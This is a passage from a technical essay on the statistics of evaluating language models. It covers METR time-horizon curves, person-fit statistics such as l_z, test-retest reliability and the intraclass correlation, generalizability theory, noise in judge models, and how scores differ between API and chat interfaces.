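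As a test, METR counted every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The failures on short tasks had kept the fitted curve from being much steeper, which lengthened the 50% horizon.

METR also tried other curves, including one that caps success at 99.5% even on the easiest task. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and used each curve to predict the missing results. Giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with twelve measures of accuracy, and the shared slope scored best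 on eleven.

This means that, with about 230 tasks, the differences between fitted slopes are too noisy to improve predictions, though the models' true slopes may still differ. The drop in fitted slope from 0.8 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore poor evidence that Opus 4.5 is less dependable relative to its ability.

### What a longer horizon measures

Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by all models, to test whether difficulty for language models rises steadily with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of that time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

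The new curve predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the two curves nearly coincide. But most of the models in the table above have 80% horizons between 15 and 30 minutes, a range where the time humans take is a poor predictor of difficulty. The 80% horizons may therefore be less stable than the 50% horizons, which lie above that range.

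Nguyen and Fithian also estimated a single ability for each model, much like θ in the Rasch model. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's time horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's 50% horizon is in effect an ability score in units people can understand. Like any single ability score, it can rise because a model solves harder tasks or because it fails fewer easy ones.

### Comparing the curve with a human one

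Both horizons use a fixed success rate, and METR's human testers did not meet those rates on long tasks either. The curve fitted to their results falls to 50% at 98 minutes. One analyst has proposed defining the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than these testers, which is where the two curves cross. For GPT-5, that was about four and a half hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon.

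The proposal relies on the slope, so the slope's problems affect it too. Claude Opus 4.5's slope was almost the same as the humans', so the two curves were nearly parallel and crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The crossing point fell to 36 minutes under the assumption that better-motivated people would complete half of the 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% that the human curve predicts. Comparing people and models at a few fixed task lengths would use the same results without depending on where two nearly parallel curves meet.

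## Person-fit statistics: detecting failures that ability does not predict

Person-fit statistics measure how well a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers matches what their ability predicts. Examiners have long looked for test-takers whose answers don't fit their scores, and these statistics flag them. A student who copies from a stronger neighbour may solve some of the hardest questions and still miss easy ones. A careless student misses questions they could easily have answered, and a student who skips a line on the answer sheet puts right answers in the wrong places.

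A language model with a weak floor produces a similar pattern, solving hard items and failing items that should be easy for it. Person-fit statistics require only one run per item, which is all that most benchmarks collect, so if they could measure the floor, evaluators could apply them to existing results.

### Measuring surprise

Suppose that, under an item response model, a language model's probabilities of answering each of ten items correctly are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows three possible results, with the language model's ability held fixed so that these probabilities don't change.

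| Items missed | Score | Guttman errors | Outfit | Infit | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four hardest | 6 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.51 | +1.0 |
| The easiest and the three hardest | 6 | 6 | 10.2 | 1.26 | −1.9 |
| The 0.5 and 0.4 items only | 8 | 4 | 1.58 | 1.59 | −1.3 |

A Guttman error is a pair of items in which the test-taker misses the easier one and solves the harder one. In the second row, the model missed the easiest item and solved six harder ones, which makes six errors. The count uses only the items' order of difficulty, so missing a 0.99 item and solving a 0.98 item counts the same as missing it and solving a 0.1 item.

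Infit and outfit also use the size of each surprise. For each item, the standardised residual is

z = (X − P) / √(P(1 − P))

where X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the predicted probability. Outfit is the average of z² over the items. Missing the 0.99 item gives a z of about −10, and its square accounts for nearly all of the outfit of 10.2 in the second row. Infit adds up (X − P)² over the items and divides by the sum of P(1 − P), which gives more weight to items with nearly even odds. Both statistics are close to 1 when the answers are about as unpredictable as they should be. Linacre (1997), in *Lz*, treats values above 1.3 as noisy and values below 0.7 as too predictable. By that rule outfit flags the slip on the easiest item and infit misses it.

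The l_z statistic, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced in 1985, is based on the probability of the whole pattern. Its starting point is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of that probability:

l = Σ [X ln P + (1 − X) ln(1 − P)]

l_z = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

E(l) is the average log-likelihood that the predictions imply, and Var(l) is its variance:

E(l) = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

Var(l) = Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P/(1 − P))]²

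For the ten items, E(l) is −4.04 and the standard deviation of l is 1.57. Missing the four hardest items gives an l of −2.45, which is 1.0 standard deviations above average. Missing the easiest item and the three hardest gives −7.05, which is 1.9 standard deviations below average. Both patterns give a score of six, but the second is 99 times less likely.

Even so, −1.9 is weak evidence of a problem, because a model whose true success probabilities matched the predictions would get −1.9 or lower in about 5% of runs.

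Linacre found l_z less sensitive than outfit. He judged 12 artificial answer patterns for a 20-item rating scale worth attention, of which outfit flagged nine and l_z flagged one. Both flagged the most extreme misfits, such as a test-taker who did best on the hardest items. These results may not apply to items marked right or wrong.

### When the ability comes from the same answers

Nobody knows a model's true ability, so the analyst estimates it from the answers. This pulls the predictions towards those answers and makes l_z vary less than it should, so an analyst who uses the ordinary cut-offs will miss real misfits.

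Snijders published a correction in 2001. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives the same correction in a simpler form, which replaces Var(l) with a smaller variance:

corrected variance = Var(l) − Var(θ̂) · [Σ P′ ln(P/(1 − P))]²

Here θ̂ is the estimated ability, Var(θ̂) is its sampling variance, and P′ is the rate at which P rises with ability. Items easier than the model's level contribute positive terms to the sum, and harder items contribute negative ones. In the ten-item example, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Fitting a Rasch model to the score of six changes the second pattern's l_z from −1.9 to −1.8, and the correction makes no visible difference.

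On an easy test, almost every term is positive and the correction is large. With 100 items, half with a predicted success probability of 0.99 and half with 0.90, the uncorrected l_z of a well-fitting model would have a standard deviation of only about 0.28, so it would almost never reach a cut-off of −2. A leading model is in this situation on a benchmark of easy items, where the floor matters most. If all the items were equally easy, the Rasch model could not detect any misfit, because every response pattern with the same score would be equally likely.

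Sinharay also found that some textbooks and software adjust the average of l_z unnecessarily, which can cause false alarms on short tests. In simulations with 12 items and a cut-off meant to flag 1% of well-fitting test-takers, a widely used package flagged 1.6%. Without the adjustment, and with the same type of ability estimate, the rate was 1.2%.

Short tests also make real misfit hard to detect. The model from the previous sections has an ability of 2 and a lapse rate of 0.05, and its benchmark has 90% easy items and 10% hard ones. If the benchmark had 100 items and their difficulties were known exactly, the model's corrected l_z would fall below the usual 5% cut-off (−1.64) only about 40% of the time.

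On a very short test, rule-of-thumb cut-offs can flag so many ordinary people that they are of little use for judging any one test-taker. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) used two seven-item rating scales, one on PC skills and one on mobile-device skills. An infit below 0.70 is usually taken as a sign that answers are too predictable. Infit was below 0.70 for 38% of the people on the first scale and 37% on the second. The figures for language models were 43% and 53%.

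### Models on a human scale of difficulty

Researchers first applied person fit to chatbots to catch students who cheat with them. In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2025) used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students and a 20-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. They ran ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times each on both tests, treating each run as another student. They then calculated four statistics based on Guttman errors or related comparisons with the ideal pattern.

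When chatbots made up 5% of the group, every chatbot fitted worse than the humans on all four statistics in both tests. At 25%, most of the differences were no longer statistically significant. This is partly because Strugatski and Alexandron raised the share by cutting the number of humans from 380 to 60, which left less data, but the gap itself also narrowed. These statistics take the order of difficulty from the whole group, so a larger share of chatbots moves that order closer to the chatbots' own. A model's misfit therefore depends on who else took the test, and could shrink between two releases just because more models like it had joined the pool.

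The chatbots' misfit was also not evidence of carelessness, because a chatbot that reliably solved every item it could solve would still misfit if different items were hard for it than for people. The clearest evidence of such differences comes from studies of differential item functioning, which occurs when two groups of test-takers with the same ability have different chances of success on an item. Test developers normally check for it to find questions that are unfair to, for example, people taking a mathematics test in their second language.

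In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared humans with six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They again ran each chatbot 20 times, using the same chemistry test and a 40-item version of the entrance exam section. For each item, they predicted success from the test-taker's score on the other items, then checked whether knowing if the test-taker was a human or a chatbot improved the prediction. The prediction improved meaningfully for 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 entrance exam items.

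As a check, Zeinfeld and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times with a random group of humans in place of the chatbots. The method flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it repeatedly flagged three items, all of which barely correlated with the rest of the test. They therefore recommend trusting the method only for items that correlate reasonably well with the others.

Some of the differences in chemistry were very large. These are raw success rates on eight of the flagged items.

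| Chemistry item | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 6: diagram of particles in solution | 92% | 48% |
| 7: diagram of particles in solution | 97% | 67% |
| 14: several-step calculation with gas volume | 83% | 46% |
| 15: proportions of gas volumes | 78% | 37% |
| 12: what happens when salt dissolves | 56% | 87% |
| 16: concentration after several dilutions | 43% | 92% |
| 17: conservation of mass | 48% | 98% |
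| 19: oxidation and reduction | 37% | 80% |

A chatbot that fails item 7 but solves item 19 has made a Guttman error on the human scale. If it does so because it handles diagrams badly and oxidation rules well, it will probably repeat the error. Two chemistry experts gave roughly this explanation, but it is tentative because they knew in advance which group each item favoured and didn't examine any unflagged items for comparison.

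Human difficulty predicts model success poorly in other subjects too. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested 18 open models on 549 reading, history and economics questions from a national assessment of American students. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave to the right answer with the success rate that an item response model predicted for an average student. The correlations were mostly weak. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds they were negative, so the models tended to give the right answer a higher probability on questions that children found harder. Students' actual success rates correlated almost perfectly with the predictions. *Humanity's First Exam* found a similar reversal across skills.

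A scale of human difficulty is still useful for checking whether a model fails tasks that people find trivial, but an evaluator can't use it to tell which of those failures are unexpected given the model's own ability.

### Models compared with other models

Difficulty estimates from a pool of language models avoid this problem. The closest study to a person-fit analysis of this kind is *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* by Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025). They gave 71 models 100 multiple-choice questions in each of 11 medical topics, asking each question once at temperature zero. They dropped questions that didn't measure the same ability as the rest of their topic, fitted a separate two-parameter model to each topic, and grouped the questions by difficulty.

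GPT-5's success rate fell steadily as questions got harder, reaching 66% on the hardest group. OpenAI's codex-mini did worse on the "extremely easy" questions (88.5% right) than on the "easy" ones (98.1%). Four of the 15 weakest models showed similar reversals. Luo, Wu and colleagues suggest that such models respond more to how familiar a question looks than to how hard it is, and they use a person-fit statistic closely related to l_z as supporting evidence.

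Codex-mini's pattern is consistent with a floor problem, but the evidence is weak. The percentages match groups of 52 questions. If so, codex-mini missed six of the easiest questions and one in the next group, a difference that chance could produce. Among the weak models, codellama-7b-instruct-solidity got 9.6% of easy questions and 13.7% of medium ones right, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. The study marked any reply other than a single letter as wrong, so this model may have failed to follow the format.

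In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at individual answers instead of whole patterns. They ran 18 leading models once each on 800 benchmark items in coding, mathematics and general knowledge, and used scores for open-ended replies as well. They estimated model abilities and item difficulties together, then calculated the standardised residual z for each model on each item. A large negative residual is an unexpected failure, while a large positive one is an unexpected success, which may mean the model had seen the answer in training.

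To test the method, Li and colleagues changed some wrong answers to right ones, at rates from 0.5% to 5%, and checked whether they could detect the changes from the residuals. When they used difficulties and abilities estimated from the original data, a randomly chosen altered answer had a higher residual than a randomly chosen unaltered one more than 99.5% of the time. Detection was worse when they re-estimated everything from the altered data, because the new estimates partly fit the false successes.

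An evaluator comparing two releases could also use a fixed reference, by estimating item difficulties from earlier models and keeping them unchanged. Otherwise the new release's own failures would make the failed items look harder and therefore less surprising. We can learn little about the floor from the detection rate, though, because Li and colleagues planted only unexpected successes. They also chose the easiest cases to spot, where a weak model had failed a hard item. How well residuals would reveal unexpected failures is unknown.

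No published study appears to have used person fit to track a model's floor from one version to the next. The medical study compares different models at one time, and *DualEval* uses residuals to look for contaminated data. Any argument for or against using person fit to measure the floor therefore depends mostly on the properties of the statistics.

### Misfit without carelessness

Low person fit can have several causes other than slips, including memorisation. A model that has seen the answers to some hard items in training will solve those items unexpectedly. The model in the third row of the first table could be an example. It solved all six of the easiest items, and its l_z is −1.3 only because it also solved the two hardest.

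Memorised items are another case of differential item functioning, because they are easier for models that have seen them than for equally able models that have not. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured this by comparing success on each item's original wording and on a paraphrase. They used published results from four benchmarks for 47 public models, along with 74 models that other researchers had fine-tuned under known conditions, some of which had trained on the test questions.

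Training on the test questions increased a model's advantage on the original wording over the paraphrase by an average of 18.7 percentage points, compared with its base model. For two models that had trained only on the legitimate training questions, the change was −1.2 points. The comparison with a base model is needed because a paraphrase can be harder than the original. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, even the clean base models did about 21 points better on the original wording. The method fails when the paraphrase itself has leaked. Models that had trained on the paraphrased test showed a change of −9.1 points.

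Among the public models, the excess advantage was at most 3.5 points in 95% of cases. The largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on grade-school mathematics. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the misfit among these models, although they are now old.

Memorisation can also hide poor worst-case performance. If a model has memorised the answers to easy items, it will stop failing them in their original wording, and its person fit will improve even if it has become no more reliable. Testing paraphrases of those items would expose this.

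A specialised skill profile can also look like carelessness. In the medical study, Kimi-k2 ranked 12th overall but was almost one standard deviation ahead of GPT-5 on communication skills. An analyst who fitted a single ability to all 11 topics would see Kimi-k2 fail seemingly easy questions for its level in its weak topics and solve harder ones in its strong topics. Luo, Wu and colleagues fitted each topic separately, which removes much of this pattern but makes the estimates less certain, since only 31 communication questions passed the screening.

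Land and Bikel found wrong answer keys in several benchmarks, and these errors distort l_z most on easy items. If the key to the easiest of the ten items were wrong, a model that answered that item correctly and missed only the three hardest would get an l_z of −1.9, the same as a model that missed those three and also got the easiest item wrong.

### A more able model can fit worse

These causes matter less in a comparison between releases if they affect both equally. But l_z would still be a flawed floor measure on a clean test of a single skill, because it measures how surprising a slip is, and the same slip is more surprising in a more able model.

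If a newer version's ability is higher by 1, its odds of success on each of the same ten items are 2.7 times as high. If it still misses the easiest item and, of the others, only the two hardest, its l_z is −2.6, compared with −1.9 for the older version. Its person fit is worse, even though it missed the same easy item and solved one more hard one.

The fall occurs even when ability is not known in advance. The table uses the old model and its two successors from the section on item response theory, with 90 easy items and 10 hard ones. This time the analyst knows the difficulties but estimates ability from the answers. The last three rows are approximate averages.

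| | Old model | More able successor | More careful successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ability θ | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Lapse rate λ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Success on easy items | 93.3% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Corrected l_z | −1.6 | −2.8 | −0.5 |
| Ability estimated from easy items only | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Ability estimated from hard items only | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

The more able successor fails slightly fewer easy items than the old model, yet its l_z is much lower. The lower value correctly reflects that its remaining failures are less expected given its ability. But a user who relied on l_z to judge whether the new version fails easy tasks less often would wrongly conclude that it does not.

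Uncertainty about the easiest items makes l_z still harder to interpret. If the true success probability on the first of the ten items were 0.999 instead of 0.99, missing it would give an l_z of −3.5 instead of −1.9. Those two probabilities are hard to tell apart with one run from each of 100 models, since nearly every model would get the item right in either case.

The last two rows of the table suggest a better use of the same data. Sinharay notes that l_z tests for misfit of any kind, and that a more specific test may be more powerful when the analyst knows what to look for. One such test, published by Sinharay and Jensen in 2019, checks whether a test-taker shows the same ability on two sets of items. Applied to easy and hard items, it would distinguish the two successors, because the more able one gains mainly on the hard items and the more careful one almost entirely on the easy items.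 It would still need many items, as does a simple count of failures in each set.

Splitting the items doesn't remove the ambiguity of single runs, which affects person fit as much as lapse rates. The l_z of −1.9 would be the same whether the model misses the easiest item in one run out of a hundred or in every run. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their residuals.

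## Test–retest reliability: is the model consistent, or only the score?

Repeating a test shows directly whether a model fails the same item again. Test–retest reliability is how closely the results agree when the same test-taker repeats the same test.

Test–retest reliability can mean that the total score repeats or that the result on each item repeats. A total can stay within a point while a fifth of the items change between right and wrong. Model A is perfectly repeatable in both senses even though it always fails the same ten items, because repeatability doesn't depend on correctness.

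### A stable total can hide changing results

In *CrossProjection* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about drawings of buildings, a model called Terra got 46 of 96 questions right in each of two rounds, but between the rounds ten of its answers went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how well agents operate parts of a web page such as sliders, found the same pattern with GPT-5 mini. Working from screenshots alone, the model passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in both runs, but 48 tasks (17.3%) had a different result the second time.

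Some items change by chance from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the changes mostly cancel in the total. If a share f of N items changes between two runs, the two scores typically differ by about √(f/N). With 500 items and a fifth of them changing, the typical difference is 2 points. With 5,000 items and the same share changing, the model is no more consistent, but the difference falls to 0.6 points, so a steady total may only reflect a long test.

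The changes also tend to occur on particular items. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases, and the agent's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. It passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in a model's results comes from differences between items and how much from luck. For right-or-wrong items, it is

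ICC = Var(p) / [m(1 − m)]

Here m is the model's mean success probability, and Var(p) is the variance of p across items. The denominator is the variance of a single result on a randomly chosen item. The ICC is 1 if every p is 0 or 1, and 0 if p is the same on every item. It is also the correlation between the results of two runs.

Models A, B and C all have m = 0.9, so the denominator is 0.09 for each. Model C has p = 1 on 80 items and p = 0.5 on 20. The mean of p² is 0.85, so the variance of p is 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04 and the ICC is 0.04/0.09 = 0.44.

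| Model | ICC | pass^2 | pass@2 | Items that change between two runs | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 90% | 0% | 1 |
| B | 0 | 81% | 99% | 18% | 0.64 |
| C | 0.44 | 85% | 95% | 10% | 0.80 |

The other columns follow from m and the ICC. Two runs of an item both succeed with probability p², and the mean of p² is m² + Var(p), so

pass^2 = m² + Var(p)

At least one of the two runs succeeds with probability 2p − p², so pass@2 is 2m − pass^2. Subtracting one from the other gives

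pass@2 − pass^2 = 2m(1 − m)(1 − ICC)

This gap is the expected share of items whose results differ between two runs, because a pair of runs with at least one success but not two has one success and one failure.

The last column is the outcome consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents, which is the mean of (2p − 1)² over the items. An item scores 1 if p is 0 or 1, and 0 if p is a half. Expanding the square gives

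mean of (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4m(1 − m)(1 − ICC)

The score is therefore 1 minus twice the share of items that change. An evaluator who knows m and any one of these measures can calculate the others, so reporting more than one adds no evidence.

All of them depend only on the mean and variance of p, and very different models can share both. Suppose a model always fails 4.7% of items and has a 94.4% chance of solving each of the rest. It has the same average and ICC as model C, but C can solve every item. C's pass@4 is 98.75%, compared with 95.3% for this model, so telling them apart takes more than two runs per item.

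A high ICC or consistency score also doesn't show whether the repeated results are right. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about medical records, therefore separates the cases a model gets right on every run (pass^k), which alone measure the floor, from those on which it gives the same wrong verdict every time.

Some papers calculate an ICC across models instead of items, to find out whether total scores are repeatable enough to rank the models. In *Business Arena* (2026), where each model ran a simulated business ten times, differences between models explained 64.8% of the variation in final scores. Adding one very weak model would raise that figure without making any model more consistent.

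### Few runs make a model look more consistent

An evaluator has to estimate p from K runs. Chance variation in those runs raises an item's consistency score by 4p(1 − p)/K on average. With one run, every estimate of p is 0 or 1, so every model would get a perfect score. Model B, whose true score is 0.64, would average 0.82 with two runs and 0.71 with five.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and used the uncorrected formula, which on average understates the shortfall from 1 by a fifth. An agent with a true score of 0.75 would get about 0.80. Multiplying the shortfall by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs per task, removes the bias. The correction matters most when two models have different numbers of runs, because the one with fewer runs will look more consistent.

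Estimates of the ICC can have the same bias. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. The estimated ICC was 0.43 with two runs per question and fell steadily to 0.30 with all 64. Their formula treats all the variation in observed success rates as real differences between questions, but with few runs much of it is luck. Subtracting the variation expected from luck corrects the estimate.

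### How much repetition helps on code problems

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) make that correction in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each model five times per problem under each of two versions of the instructions, for 15,840 runs in total. An online judge ran every program against hidden tests. The table shows five of the models under the more detailed instructions, and its fourth column is calculated from the paper's estimates.

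| Model | Average score | Solved on all five runs | Problems that change between two runs | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 75.8% | 7.9% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 67.7% | 12.7% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 47.5% | 10.9% | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3% | 43.4% | 8.5% | 0.83 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 32.3% | 2.2% | 0.95 |

The ICC ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model had the same result on all five runs for 80% of problems. These models were therefore closer to model A than to model B, at least at the low temperature of 0.3 that most of them used. Qwen-Turbo had the highest ICC, mainly because it failed most of the problems every time.

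The ICC also limits how much repeated runs can improve a score's precision. If the 99 problems stand for a larger set of similar ones, the variance of the average score with N problems and R runs each is

[Var(p) + mean of p(1 − p) / R] / N

Extra runs shrink only the second term, so they can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1/ICC. For the median model that factor is 1.34, which would make a confidence interval 14% narrower. The largest possible narrowing for any model was 23%. If an evaluator cares only about these 99 problems, the first term drops out and more runs keep improving the estimate.

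Treating all 495 runs of a model as independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for these 99. With proper intervals for new problems, the data did not show which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on a test like this is to measure how much of the variation is luck, which is impossible with a single run.

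### Why the correlation can fall as a model improves

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed their results on about the same share of problems, but their ICCs are 0.66 and 0.83, respectively. The difference comes from the ICC's denominator, m(1 − m), which is largest when the average score m is 50% and shrinks to zero as m nears 100%. Gemini failed far fewer problems, so the same amount of luck made up a larger share of the variation in its results.

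The ICC can therefore mislead anyone comparing two releases. Here are three successive versions of an imaginary model on 100 items.

| Version | Success probability | Average score | Items that change between two runs | ICC | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 on 50 items, 0.5 on 20, 0 on 30 | 60% | 10% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Second | 1 on 80 items, 0.5 on 20 | 90% | 10% | 0.44 | 0.80 |
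| Third | 1 on 80 items, 0.9 on 20 | 98% | 3.6% | 0.08 | 0.93 |

The second version solves the 30 items that the first always failed, which raises the ceiling. The third fails far less often on the flaky items, which raises the floor. The ICC falls both times, even though the third version is by far the most dependable.

The ICC can also rise while a model's results become less repeatable. On the hardest GAIA questions, Mustahsan and colleagues found an ICC of 0.63 for GPT-5 and 0.30 for GPT-4o, and concluded that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more accurate. But GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of these questions correctly, so most of its results were repeated failures. The formula for the gap between pass@2 and pass^2 implies that about 9% of GPT-4o's results would change between two runs, compared with 18% of GPT-5's.

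Sometimes a lower ICC does reflect a less consistent model. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o (77% against 64%) but had a lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74) when both used web search. By the same formula, 18% of GPT-5's results would change between two runs, against 12% of GPT-4o's. Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also improves, but a developer who followed that rule would reject both improvements in the imaginary model.

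The ICC can be high even when the average score is high. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 97.8% on *Humanity's First Exam* and failed mostly the same items every time, which implies an ICC of roughly 0.9.

The consistency score has the opposite problem near 100%, because it cannot fall below (2m − 1)². A model that averages 98% will score at least 0.92 even if its failures are random. The score therefore depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their reliability metrics as independent of it. This matters when they compare newer agents with older ones. The share of items whose results change between runs and the share that fail every time are easier to interpret, if the evaluator reports them alongside the average.

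### Separating model, item, wording and run

Repeating an identical prompt doesn't measure other sources of variation, such as wording. Generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed to study exam marks, splits the variation in scores into variance components, one for each source. These are the main components in a study that gives several models the same items, in several wordings and with several runs:

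| Component | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Model | Some models do better overall |
| Item | Some items are harder for every model |
| Wording | Some wordings lower scores for every model |
| Model × item | A model does unusually well or badly on a particular item |
| Model × wording | A wording suits some models better than others |
| Model × item × wording | A model fails one wording of an item and solves another |
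| Run | Results differ although everything else is the same |

A model's consistent failures on particular items contribute to the model × item component of score variance, while its random failures contribute to the run component. With one run per item, an analyst can subtract the model's average and the item's difficulty, but the remainder mixes these two components. A second run is needed to separate them, because it shows which failures recur.

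Kishore (2026) illustrates the method in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* with simulated data, in which three language models rate 120 written requests by learners of English, with five runs for each of four wordings of the instructions. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agree very closely, with a median reliability of 0.93. The reliability of a single rating falls to 0.74 when disagreement between models and between wordings also counts as error. Five runs with the same model and wording raise it only to 0.78, while four ratings from two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88.

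In real tests, the size of the components depends heavily on the task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined a safety benchmark on which three other models judged the replies. Differences between the judges contributed 44% of the variance of the average score, while random variation between runs contributed less than 0.5%. On individual items, variation between runs was one of the larger components, but it nearly vanished from the average because the study averaged so many judgments.

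On a multiple-choice knowledge test with an answer key, differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average. The model × item component accounted for 10.5%, and all the components involving wording together accounted for only 2.7%. The 2.7% excludes a fifth wording, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter and led to many cut-off replies. If Messing had included it and marked those replies wrong, the share from wording would have been 70%.

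An interval based only on repeated runs can be much too narrow for a general claim. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents working at a command line, uses intervals that reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. These intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's wider intervals, which also allow for a different choice of tasks and agent software, overlap for all 16. The leaderboard's intervals are still right for predicting whether a model would get the same score again on those tasks with the same software.

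### When the marking is what changes

A model that marks answers can give the same answers different marks each time. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, kept two models' answers to 500 prompts fixed and had GPT-4.1 compare them three times in one day, at temperature zero. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21% of prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another. Of the 105 that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

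When Yorke asked the judge for a verdict without any reasoning, its verdict changed on only 5.6% of prompts, but ties rose from 18.5% of verdicts to 43.5%. A judge can be more repeatable because it makes fewer distinctions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two other judges changed about 14% of their verdicts on repeated runs, and the changes were concentrated in certain questions. An evaluator can measure this noise separately by having the judge mark the same saved answers twice.

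Adding test items doesn't remove the error that arises when a judge consistently favours one system. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 scores that nine judges gave on a scale of 0 to 5, with three runs of each judgment. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, this error limited the reliability of a ranking by one judge to 0.60, or to 0.80 when the panel included only six current judges. Having judges choose between two replies instead of scoring each one raised the limit to 0.99, but the reply shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often.

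Anand also describes a fault that would ruin any test–retest study. The service that passed requests to the judges had stored their earlier replies, so 99.8% of the repeated requests initially returned an exact copy, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

### The same model in a chat window

Most benchmarks test a model through its API, the interface for programmers, while most people use a chat website or app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the two for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, or 63 combinations. They ran each item five times through each, sending matching prompts within seconds of each other and starting every run in a new chat.

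Accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the API than in the chat window. Two runs of the same item produced one right and one wrong answer 3.1% of the time through the API and 5.2% of the time in the chat window. This increase was largest for GPT-5.4 Thinking, from 3.5% to 9.1%, and smallest for Claude Opus 4.6, from 1.6% to 2.2%.

Much of the lower agreement may follow from the lower accuracy. For a model that averages 95%, a drop of 3.4 points with no change in the ICC would increase the share of changing results by about 60%, close to the observed rise. But in one experiment, agreement fell while the accuracy gap hardly changed. Chat products add hidden instructions to each conversation, and when Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of these to their API requests, agreement fell to 95.4%, statistically indistinguishable from agreement in the chat window.

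The choice of interface can also change which model scores higher. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat window (90.8% to 93.9%). Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the companies served exactly the same model both ways, so some of the differences may come from the models rather than the interfaces.

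### When the model changes behind its name

A retest weeks later may not test the same model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In version drift, the provider changes how it delivers the model without replacing it. In product drift, the provider replaces the model or sends requests to another one under the same name. The user may see no sign of either change.

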